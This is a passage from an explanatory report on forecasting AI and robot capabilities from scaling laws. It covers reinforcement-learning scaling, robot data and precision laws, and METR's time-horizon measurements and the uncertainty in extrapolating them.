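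"Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning" replaces the score with intrinsic performance, the least compute with which any model in a family, whatever its size, reaches the same score. Suppose that reaching 10 points takes at least 8 units of compute and reaching 20 takes at least 10. An agent that improves from 10 points to 20 doubles its score, but its intrinsic performance rises only from 8 to 10.

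On this scale, results followed a regular pattern:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions with the environment. The other symbols are positive constants. The first term on the right is large when the model is too small, and the second is large when it has had too few interactions. Once the first term dominates, more interactions improve performance very little. The formula fitted results from three video games, from a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 and from a simple digit-labelling task, when the researchers left out the start of training.

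The constants differed greatly between tasks. To use compute efficiently, a model needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as a model of the same size needed on digit labelling. One likely reason is the delay between an action and its reward. When the researchers made the training method for the digit task spread credit for each reward over more past actions, the practice needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly in proportion. A shopping agent that learns only after 50 messages whether it got a good deal may therefore need far more practice than one that gets feedback on every message.

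Intrinsic performance can't be used to predict scores that no run has reached, a serious limitation for forecasting that Hilton and colleagues acknowledge. In the example above, a forecaster might predict an intrinsic performance of 50 for a larger run. This means the agent will be as good as the best agent that can be trained with 50 units of compute, but nobody knows how many points that agent would score.

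Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested another solution on StarPilot and on Craftax, a survival game with enemies and dungeons. Each agent played the same 1,024 levels alone. The researchers compared agents in pairs, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. They expected the rating to rise by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute.

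Each compute budget had its own training runs, so these were across-run forecasts. The researchers fitted the line to budgets of up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and tested it at ten and a hundred times that amount. At ten times, the forecast was 41 points too high in StarPilot and 45 too low in Craftax. At a hundred times, it was about 80 points too high in both games, so an agent as strong as the forecast would beat the real one about 61% of the time. Part of that error may come from the training settings, because searching for the best ones at that budget would have taken too much compute. Similar lines fitted to the raw scores extrapolated considerably worse.

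An error of 80 rating points over a hundredfold extrapolation is small by the standards of this field. But a rating measures an agent only relative to the other agents in the comparison. For example, the owner of a dishwasher robot can't tell from a gain of 200 rating points how many plates it will break.

### Lucky and unlucky runs

Two runs with the same recipe can end differently, because chance affects the model's initial parameters, the order of its tasks and the actions it tries. Researchers control this chance with a number called a random seed, and repeat a run with several seeds to see how much the results vary. Across three repeats of Khatri and colleagues' recipe, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015. Hilton and colleagues chose games for their relatively steady learning curves and averaged over several seeds, but a lot of variation remained.

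Zheng and colleagues ran ten seeds for each setting when they fitted their performance forecasts, then averaged the middle half of the results. This makes the trend more stable, but if two of the ten runs fail completely, the average excludes them. A developer who can afford only one large run would still face a 20% chance of failure and needs a forecast that includes it.

Variation is largest when the agent must discover something before it can earn any reward. RL can only strengthen actions the agent has tried. In the mathematics training described above, the model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts fail, because no attempt is better than the average.

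Suppose a robot gets no reward until it opens a stiff dishwasher latch, and its exploratory movements succeed once in 5,000 attempts on average. Of many such robots, 82% would still have a score of zero after 1,000 attempts, 37% after 5,000, and 5% after 15,000. Once a robot succeeds, training can reinforce the movement, and the robot's score may rise quickly. The average curve for hundreds of robots would look smooth and easy to extrapolate, even though each robot's own curve is flat and then jumps.

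A long flat stretch also doesn't mean the jump is near. If each attempt has the same small chance of success, a robot that has failed 10,000 times will need as many more attempts, on average, as one that has just started. Forecasters usually don't know that chance, and a run of failures only sets an upper limit on it. Cheng and colleagues note that 1,024 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.29%. On one coding problem, the untrained Qwen model failed all 1,024 times, while the version trained on mathematics and code succeeded 74 times. Showing the agent a successful demonstration at the start can make such jumps depend less on luck.

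### When the agent's actions change its experience

In the mathematics runs, unlike in most agents' work, a wrong answer to one problem had no effect on the next. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes training on a fixed set of answers from training on answers that the current model produces. Khatri and colleagues' runs are of the second kind, but their problems still came from a fixed collection. When an agent acts over many steps, its policy also determines which situations it meets. Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn interaction and agentic tasks to future work, so their results are only indirect evidence about such training.

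Extending a learning curve assumes that later training resembles earlier training. For example, a shopping agent learning to buy bicycles may begin as a poor negotiator. Most sellers stop replying after its first offer, so it gets plenty of practice at opening offers and almost none at inspecting a bicycle or arranging payment. As its opening offers improve, it reaches those later stages more often and may turn out to be bad at them. Its early scores would have been of little use in predicting this, because they came from different situations.

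An agent can lose old skills as it learns new ones, which contradicts another assumption behind extending a learning curve. In Craftax, an agent can earn reward by fighting enemies or by finding the entrance to the dungeon, which is harder. Zheng and colleagues found that agents trained with up to 10¹⁴ operations got better at fighting but rarely entered the dungeon, regardless of model size. Agents trained with three times as many operations had learned to enter the dungeon but had largely stopped fighting on the way.

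This change also disrupted the comparison between model sizes. The larger model was ahead at 10¹⁴ operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that an agent that swaps one skill for another needs no extra capacity, so a smaller model benefits from more practice for the same compute. Comparing the two sizes only at the middle budget would have led to the wrong conclusion about larger runs. The researchers tested only one training algorithm and suspect that others would behave differently. They also doubt that one scaling law holds for every environment.

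Zheng and colleagues could also test every agent under the same conditions, because a game level restarts exactly as it was. In a marketplace, sellers may remember an agent's earlier versions, so later versions may face different conditions.

The largest Craftax run used 135 billion frames, each a single observation of the game. A robot making ten observations a second would need more than 400 years to collect that many. Roboticists therefore often try to predict a robot's skill from the amount of recorded data instead of the length of a training run.

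## Predicting robot skill from data and model size

A plot of robot skill against the amount of recorded data can be used to forecast across training runs, since each point comes from a separately trained policy. Producing these points takes a lot of work, because someone has to record demonstrations, train a policy on each subset and watch a robot attempt the task many times. Most robotics papers contain no such plot, and many of the existing plots have only two or three points.

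### Few studies and short ranges

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, looked for scaling experiments in 327 papers on large learned models for robots and found them in only 13%. Twenty-six papers varied the amount of data, 22 varied the size of the model and one varied compute. That paper didn't report the compute directly, so Sartor and Thompson estimated it from the hardware and training time.

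Because a paper often tests several tasks, a separate power law with a floor was fitted to each experiment that had at least three data points. The values in the last column are calculated from the median exponent, without the floor.

| What grew | Curves | Mean exponent | Median exponent | Growth needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.276 | 0.217 | 24 times |
| Model size | 34 | 0.246 | 0.172 | 56 times |
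| Compute | 24 | 0.141 | 0.105 | 736 times |

The typical data experiment varied the amount of data only tenfold, so forecasting even one halving of the failures usually requires extrapolation. Across experiments, the best success rate averaged 67%. Raising that to 99% means cutting failures by a factor of 33, which would take about ten million times the data at the median exponent and about 320,000 times at the mean. Neither estimate is a sound basis for planning a project, and the forecast depends heavily on which average the forecaster picks.

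The fits are also weaker evidence than they look. For data, the power law's median R² (the share of the variation in results that a curve accounts for) was 0.93, against 0.60 for a straight line. But a power law with a floor has three adjustable parameters, so it can often pass almost exactly through three points, whatever process produced them.

Selective reporting is a bigger worry. Sartor and Thompson suspect that researchers tend to leave out tasks on which their models' success stays at 0%. Their main analysis keeps only the curves with steady but diminishing improvement, which are 87% of the total. It drops cases in which more data made the robot worse or improved it unusually fast. This filter therefore partly produces the finding that more data brings positive but diminishing returns. Selection might also explain why failures fell faster with data on real robots (a mean exponent of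 0.357) than on simulated ones (0.262), although real robots are supposed to be harder.

For the dishwasher robot, the most relevant comparison is between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Halving the failures takes about 6 times as much data for tasks like those in the training data (mean exponent 0.389) and 88 times as much for unfamiliar ones (0.155). This gap is uncertain, though. When Sartor and Thompson dropped the fits with an R² of 0.7 or less, the exponent for unfamiliar tasks rose to 0.215, which reduces the data needed from 88 times as much to 25.

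They don't claim to predict how well a particular model will do with a given amount of data. Their averages are most useful as a rough starting point for developers who don't have a scaling curve yet.

The total amount of data may also be the wrong thing to count. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to fit such laws to robots. According to Sartor and Thompson, Lin and colleagues found that variety mattered more than the number of demonstrations. Performance followed an approximate power law in the number of different objects and places, with exponents between 0.446 and 0.844, so halving the failures takes between 2.3 and 4.7 times as many objects or places. A developer who records another 10,000 loads in the same three kitchens may gain much less than a curve plotted against demonstrations would suggest.

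### Learning from video of human hands

People handle objects in far more places than robots do, so several groups now train robots partly on recordings of people. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) used 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by people, covering nearly 10,000 scenes. Software estimated how the wrists and fingers moved, and the researchers trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model to predict those motions. A VLA model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers then fine-tuned their model on robot demonstrations of each test task, 100 for most tasks and 20 for one.

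The robot used two dexterous hands to perform five tasks: rolling up a shirt, sorting a playing card, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe. To measure the effect of data, Zheng and colleagues compared models trained on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video. They trained each with two random seeds and ran ten trials per seed on most tasks, or roughly 100 trials for each amount of data.

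The model's error in predicting human movements, on videos that it hadn't trained on, followed a straight line in the logarithm of the hours:

L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D)

The fit was very close, with an R² of 0.998. The paper defines D as hours of video, but the squared error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. Even then, the error would reach zero at roughly three million hours, so the line must bend before that.

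Average task completion on the robot rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of data to 0.71 with 20,000, with no sign of levelling off. Zheng and colleagues don't extrapolate this result. If the score kept rising by about 0.095 per doubling of data, the average rate between the first and last scores, it would reach 0.95 at about 115,000 hours. That amount is feasible to collect, since one of the projects described below already has over 100,000 hours of a different kind of data.

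The same line would pass 1, the highest possible score, at about 166,000 hours, so the real curve has to flatten before that point. The table compares the straight line with two other curves through the same two scores.

| Curve | Score at 4,000 hours | Score at 115,000 hours | Hours needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log-hours | 0.49 | 0.95 | 115,000 |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 1 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 680,000 |
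| Power law in the shortfall, with no floor | 0.53 | 0.83 | 7.9 million |

At 4,000 hours, the line and the sigmoid give the same score to two decimal places, and the power law gives a score only 0.04 higher. A hundred trials are too few to reliably distinguish scores that close. But the curves' estimates of the data needed to reach a score of 0.95 differ by a factor of almost 70. If some trials fail for reasons that more video can't fix, such as a hand that is too weak, the score may never reach 0.95.

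The completion score also gives partial credit, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95% success rate. In a separate experiment, a humanoid robot had to put three plates in a dish rack. For each plate, it earned 0.11 each for picking the plate up, passing it to the other hand and placing it upright. A robot that picked up and passed all three plates and then dropped them would score about two-thirds without putting anything in the rack.

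### Fitted trends and unseen results

Three other projects have reported that robots improve with scale. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VLA, a model trained on recordings of people remotely operating two-armed robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report from Xiaomi's robotics team, describes a VLA model that learned from people using handheld grippers. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (*RoboJEPA*, 2026) varied the size of a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after a robot's actions. A planner searches for the actions whose predicted outcome looks most like a picture of the goal.

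For a forecaster, the main question is whether any of these projects predicted a result that it had kept out of the fit.

| Study | What varied | Result on robots | Predicted an unseen point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | Completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 | No |
| Wu and colleagues | 3,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data | Success rose consistently | No |
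| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 2,500 to 20,000 hours of gripper data | Success rose from 53% to 75% | No |
| Zholus and colleagues | 22 million to 8 billion parameters | Success generally rose with size | Yes, but only for the model's prediction error |

Wu and colleagues measured the trend on 25 tasks with three kinds of robot, and planned 15 trials of each task on each robot. The trend was similar on all three, which makes it more credible. They saw no sign of saturation at 20,000 hours, but they didn't fit a formula. On the full benchmark of 100 tasks and four robots, their finished model succeeded only about 17% of the time. Success could still rise a lot from that level, so the lack of a plateau is weak evidence about where one might appear.

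Their average also hid large differences between tasks, as EdgeBench's did. They tested two versions of the model, one trained with depth information, and the overall success rates were almost identical at 16.2% and 16.9%. But on one robot, adding depth raised success from 7% to 73% on one task and lowered it from 40% to 0% on another.

Xiaomi's team trained its final model on over 100,000 hours of gripper data, but its scaling comparison used at most about 20,000 hours. Each model in the comparison then received the same further training on robot data before attempting four tidying tasks in unfamiliar rooms. The success rate was 26% with no gripper data, 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours raised the rate by six percentage points.

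These figures allow a small backtest using only the results at 2,500 hours (53%) and 10,000 hours (69%). A straight line in log-hours predicts 77% at 20,000 hours, and a power law with no floor on the failure rate predicts 75%. Both are close to the actual result of 75%, but the forecast covered only one doubling, and the two curves barely differed over that range. At 100,000 hours, the line predicts 96% and the power law 84%. A forecast for the same four tasks, published before the larger training run, would have been a much more informative test.

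When the same team varied the model's size, success rose from 61% with 2 billion parameters to 75% with 5 billion and 79% with 10 billion. On a simulated kitchen benchmark, the finished model succeeded on 80% of single-skill tasks, 57% of familiar combinations of skills and 32% of new combinations. The amount of training data was the same for all three types of task, so a forecast based only on hours of data would not have predicted the drop.

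Hours of training data also aren't directly comparable across studies. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team, describes a training collection of about 38,100 hours. Almost two-thirds of it (24,808 hours) is synthetic, made by replacing the hands in 1,933 hours of human video with images of 15 different robot set-ups. The copies may teach the model about different arms, but they show no places that weren't in the original video. The Qwen team also argues that adding data from different robots can hurt performance if the recordings describe the same movement in incompatible ways. If that is right, a curve measured before someone fixes the data format can't predict performance afterwards.

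The choice of test can completely hide the benefit of scale. The Qwen team notes that models without large-scale robot pre-training match or beat those with it on standard benchmarks that closely resemble the training data. The team therefore prefers tests with unfamiliar scenes, instructions and robots.

### A forecast that was tested

Zholus and colleagues came closest to a proper test. They measured how far the world model's predictions diverged from what the cameras actually recorded over nine steps in unfamiliar scenes. They fitted four candidate formulas to models with up to 2 billion parameters, then checked each formula against models with 4 and 8 billion. The best was

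L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

where L is the prediction error, C is training compute, E is the floor and the other symbols are constants. An ordinary power law has a fixed exponent, but here the exponent changes with compute. On recordings of real robots, where the error was roughly 0.2, this formula missed the results of the larger models by 0.0006 on average. An ordinary power law missed by 0.0020. In simulated kitchens, the misses were 0.0014 and 0.0037.

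That is good evidence that prediction error can be forecast for a model two to four times larger. The evidence is somewhat weakened because the researchers used the larger models' results to choose among the four formulas, so the chosen formula's accuracy on those results probably slightly overstates how well it would forecast new ones. A stricter test would have fixed the formula first or kept the 8-billion-parameter model aside until the end.

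The formulas' predictions differ much more in the long run. For simulated kitchens, the predicted errors differ by only about 0.01 at the largest training budget, but the ordinary power law has a floor of 0.075 and the winning formula a floor of 0.171. A developer could use either formula to decide whether to train the next model, but would reach opposite conclusions about whether the approach has nearly reached its limit. Zholus and colleagues favour the higher floor and conclude that further progress will probably need more varied data, not just larger models.

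On a real robot, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50%, and picked it up and placed it correctly in 27%. The rates for the 4-billion-parameter model were 60%, 30% and 21%, respectively. The researchers measured these rates but didn't forecast them.

### The cost of precision

A robot has less room for error with a wine glass than with a plate, which a household might accept even if it leans slightly. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how much more data a robot needs as a task requires more precision. All the experiments were in simulation. In the main one, a robot arm learned by imitation to push a square peg into a square hole, with a clearance P of 4 to 10 mm between them.

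For each clearance, the researchers trained policies on different numbers of demonstrations (200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, for example), with one training run per number, and fitted a power law to the failure rate. The exponent was 0.72 at 10 mm but 0.19 at 4 mm, so halving the failure rate took 2.6 times as much data with the loose hole and 38 times as much with the tight one. The robot, algorithm and type of task were the same in both cases, so an average exponent for "robotics" could be badly wrong for any particular job.

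From these power laws, they estimated the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate at each clearance. The estimates followed a second formula, the precision law:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

Here c is the limit precision, the clearance at which the required data becomes infinite. The constant m sets how sharply the requirement rises near that limit, and n sets its overall level. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its two sets of fitted values match much better in base 2 than in base e.

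For 90% success at peg insertion, m is 28.62, n is 7.42 and c is 2.35 mm. With a clearance of 5 mm, P − c is 2.65 mm. Dividing 28.62 by 2.65 gives 10.8, and adding 7.42 gives 18.2, so N is 2^18.2, or about 300,000.

| Clearance | P − c | log₂ N | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 7.65 mm | 11.2 | about 2,300 |
| 5 mm | 2.65 mm | 18.2 | about 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 1.65 mm | 24.8 | about 28 million |

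Going from 10 mm to 5 mm multiplies the data required by about 130, and going from 5 mm to 4 mm multiplies it by about another 90. At 3 mm, the formula gives about three quadrillion demonstrations.

The larger numbers are extreme extrapolations. With 2,000 demonstrations, the fitted power laws imply success rates of about 86% at 10 mm, 50% at 5 mm and 40% at 4 mm. The estimates of the data needed are 150 times larger than that data set for 5 mm and 14,000 times larger for 4 mm. Xu and colleagues report an R² of 0.989 for the 90% curve, but many of the values of N that it fits are themselves extrapolations, and the researchers chose c to make the fits as close as possible. The high R² therefore mostly reflects agreement between two formulas. It seems plausible to me that data needs grow very steeply near some limit, but I wouldn't rely on the exact figures. The 4 mm estimate of 28 million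 demonstrations could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The limit also depends on the whole system, and a developer can change it. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c from 2.35 mm to 3.85 mm. The formula implies that, without that camera, no amount of data would be enough for a clearance of 3.5 mm. Making the task more uniform, by varying only the objects' positions, lowered c to 1.00 mm.

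Demonstrations from a less reliable expert produced better policies. The original expert, a scripted program, made two careful corrections at the entrance to the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. A second script pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time. Xu and colleagues kept only the successful attempts, and policies that learned from the second script had a much lower limit, 1.27 mm. They attribute the difference to the first expert's corrections, which paired similar camera images with different movements and so left it unclear which movement the policy should copy. A forecast for peg insertion based only on the first expert's curve would have been far too pessimistic.

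A model that is too small can hide the trend. In another task, where a robot had to roll a ball to a distant target, success stayed low with a small network and a power law fit the results poorly (R² = 0.22), but with a larger network the R² rose to 0.99. A flat curve may therefore mean that the network is too small rather than that more data has stopped helping.

### Whether prediction error tracks success

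Robot trials are slow, so developers would like to replace them with offline error, which they can calculate from recordings alone. The evidence on whether this works is mixed.

In the EgoScale experiments, the error in predicting human hand movements closely tracked the robot's task completion across all five amounts of data. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the error is a meaningful indicator of what the robot can do. Xiaomi's team also found that models with lower error succeeded more often. Xu and colleagues, however, considered using the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's, but found that it didn't always correlate reliably with success, as they note Lin and colleagues had also found. Xu's team gives no figures, so it's hard to say how often the measure failed.

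The five EgoScale models provide only narrow evidence that error predicts task completion. They shared a training recipe and differed only in how much video they were trained on. More video lowered error and raised completion, so the two were almost certain to move together, and the number of hours of video would have predicted completion about as well. Developers need error to predict completion in harder comparisons, such as between two recipes, and these five models can't show whether it does.

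Xiaomi's results hint that the same reduction in error may raise success more when it comes from a larger model than when it comes from more data. Error varied less between model sizes than between amounts of data. Yet success rose by 18 points from the smallest model to the largest, nearly as much as the 22 points from the smallest data set to the largest.

Average error can also be misleading for precision tasks, because it ignores when the errors happen. Suppose inserting a peg takes 100 steps, and the peg must be within 1 mm of the right position when it enters the hole. One policy is off by 0.5 mm at every step. Another is perfect for 99 steps and off by 5 mm at the entrance. Both have an average squared error of 0.25 mm², but only the first succeeds. Few single moments matter that much when rolling up a shirt, so average error may be a better guide for that task.

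Zholus and colleagues used a different offline error, the gap between predicted and actual scenes, and found that it correlated strongly with success in planning. On simple reaching tasks in simulation, performance improved steadily with training compute. But when the robot had to reach around a large kitchen appliance, a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion, even though prediction error kept falling as models grew.

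The researchers blamed a mismatch between training and use. The models had practised predicting only two steps ahead from their own earlier predictions, but getting around an obstacle requires looking further ahead. When the final phase of training used ten steps and sharper images, larger models became reliably better. Before that change, a forecast based on the original error curve would have been wrong about this task.

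Even with the new recipe, prediction error didn't show when a skill would appear. In a task that involved pushing an object towards a target, the success rate stayed at zero until training compute reached about 10²² arithmetic operations, even though the error was falling. Nobody knew in advance how small the error had to be for a model to succeed, which is also the problem in the dispute over emergent abilities.

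## Extending past progress over time

A developer can fit a scaling law because it knows how much data and compute went into each of its models. Outsiders rarely know either figure, but they can forecast progress over time using only each system's release date and its results on public tests. Benchmark scores limit how far such a forecast can extend because they can't exceed 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, which has no upper limit.

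### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested models on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the one shell script among four files takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a trading simulator to run much faster takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the length of each task was defined as the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a pass or failure.

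For each model, the researchers fitted the formula

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the S-shaped one from the standard model of capability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is exactly one half. The horizon for any other success rate p is

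h_p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. With those values, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 20% of four-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks.

The formula also gives a 99% horizon of 36 seconds, but the data can't support that figure. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. The owner of a dishwasher robot would probably care more about a 99% horizon than the 50% horizon.

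A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks current measurements, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

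### Why human time has to predict difficulty

The only property of a task that the formula uses is how long it takes a human. If long tasks are no harder for a model than short ones, β is close to zero and the horizon becomes meaningless. For example, with a β of 0.1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of about 0.003 seconds.

AI models succeeded less often on METR's software tasks when the tasks took humans longer. The logarithm of human completion time accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates. One likely reason is that longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong, just as a robot is less likely to load ten items correctly than one.

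Video tasks don't fit this pattern. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But a question about a long film may concern only a few moments of it, so this result doesn't show that the model could do 16 hours of work. A person with a video player can also skip to those moments, so the length of the video is a poor measure of how long the task would take a person.

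METR checked whether irrelevant footage explained why video length had little effect on success, using 3,000 questions with labels for the relevant parts of each video. The length of those parts also made almost no difference to the success of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main comparison if, for more than half of the models, doubling the length of a task raised the odds of failure by less than 28%.

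The result also depends on whose time the researchers measure. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real repair jobs from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An agent could therefore have a horizon of five hours based on the contractors' times and less than one hour based on the maintainers'. For the shopping agent, it isn't clear what to time. A seller who replies after two days makes the negotiation longer but no harder, and the hardest part may be a counter-offer that takes ten seconds to type.

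### Horizons in other domains

METR's July 2025 comparison covers nine benchmarks that other groups had built, plus data on Tesla's driver-assistance software.

| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and software | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use through a screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
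| Tesla self-driving | Calculated by a separate method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

Some benchmarks published only an overall score, which is not enough to estimate both h and β. For these, METR assumed β equaled the average from its own tasks and searched for the h that would produce the published score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%. METR warns that errors can be large when a horizon lies far from the benchmark's typical task length.

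Computer use was about two years behind the intellectual domains. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it sampled, often after the agent had planned its steps correctly. One weak skill can therefore keep a horizon short. A robot, for example, might know where a plate goes but be unable to grip it. If developers fix that skill, the horizon could lengthen suddenly. METR had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

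For driving, METR used reports from Tesla owners on how far the car travels between disengagements, the moments when a person takes over. It converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, with a mean time m between them, then

P(no takeover in time t) = exp(−t/m)

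and the 50% horizon is m · ln 2. For example, a car with a mean of 60 minutes between takeovers has a 50% horizon of 42 minutes, but completes 95% of drives only if they last about three minutes.

These data have their own bias, because owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. METR also thinks that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed to calculate a horizon. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes one company's product and not the best available driving system. (The accuracy of past predictions about self-driving cars is a separate matter.)

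For long forecasts, the difference in growth rates matters more than the difference in horizons. Over five years, a doubling time of 20 months multiplies a horizon by 8, and one of four months multiplies it by about 33,000. METR's note on limitations puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. That horizon would reach an hour in the first half of 2027 at the software rate of four months, or in late 2033 at Tesla's rate. The coffee result doesn't show which rate to use, and a single task is a weak basis for either forecast.

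The comparison also leaves out most of what people do at work. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and METR acknowledges that the benchmarks barely test their key skills. METR's own suite has no tasks that require several exchanges with a person. The shopping agent works largely through such exchanges, so a trend in METR's time horizons is only indirect evidence of how well the agent will bargain.

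Kwa and colleagues tried to estimate how much this kind of omission matters. They gave each of their longer tasks a messiness score from 0 to 16, with one point for each feature such as a changing environment, a limited resource or real-time coordination. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. Each extra point lowered success by roughly 8% compared with what the task's length would predict. Yet between early 2023 and early 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. This suggests that agents can have a shorter time horizon on messy tasks without improving more slowly on them. But a negotiation would probably score higher than any task in the suite, so applying this finding to negotiations is itself an extrapolation.

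### Choosing the window

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. An earlier version of the analysis that included only models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months, and restricting it to 2024 gave about three months. They concluded that such a short series couldn't support a forecast, so they wrote 66 tasks lasting seconds to include models as far back as GPT-2.

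The same choice mattered more a year later. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its measurements with 228 tasks. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. The table extends that estimate using the doubling times from three windows. The last column shows when the horizon would reach a working month, which METR takes to be 167 hours.

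| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 | Working month reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours | Early 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | Late summer 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | Mid-2028 |

All three forecasts start from the same model and assume exponential growth, yet after one year the highest is almost five times the lowest. A short window is better if something lasting changed around 2024, such as the arrival of large-scale RL for language models, but a long one is better if 2024 and 2025 were unusually good years. We can't tell which is true from the horizons alone.

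The starting value is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Extending those limits by a year at the 131-day doubling time gives a range of 20 to 84 hours, almost as wide as the range produced by the choice of window.

The choice of tasks affects the slope, too. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. The new suite lowered the horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper. Only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, as *How to game the METR plot* points out, and the best models of 2025 had horizons in that range. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the data show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over a few months. That seems right, given the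 width of the intervals.

### Where the scale runs out

In February 2026, about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The three trends predicted horizons of roughly 9.5, 8 and 7 hours for that date. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, longer than all three predictions.

The estimate depended so heavily on a few tasks that the same model could count as evidence for the fastest trend or the slowest. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, and it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the slowest forecast. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

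The March analysis also describes a mistake that METR had just corrected. METR's fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 320-minute figure in the table above predates this correction, so all three forecasts should probably be somewhat lower.

Even the corrected formula can give a model a shorter horizon for better results. When METR replaced every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the fitted curve shallower, and without them it was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

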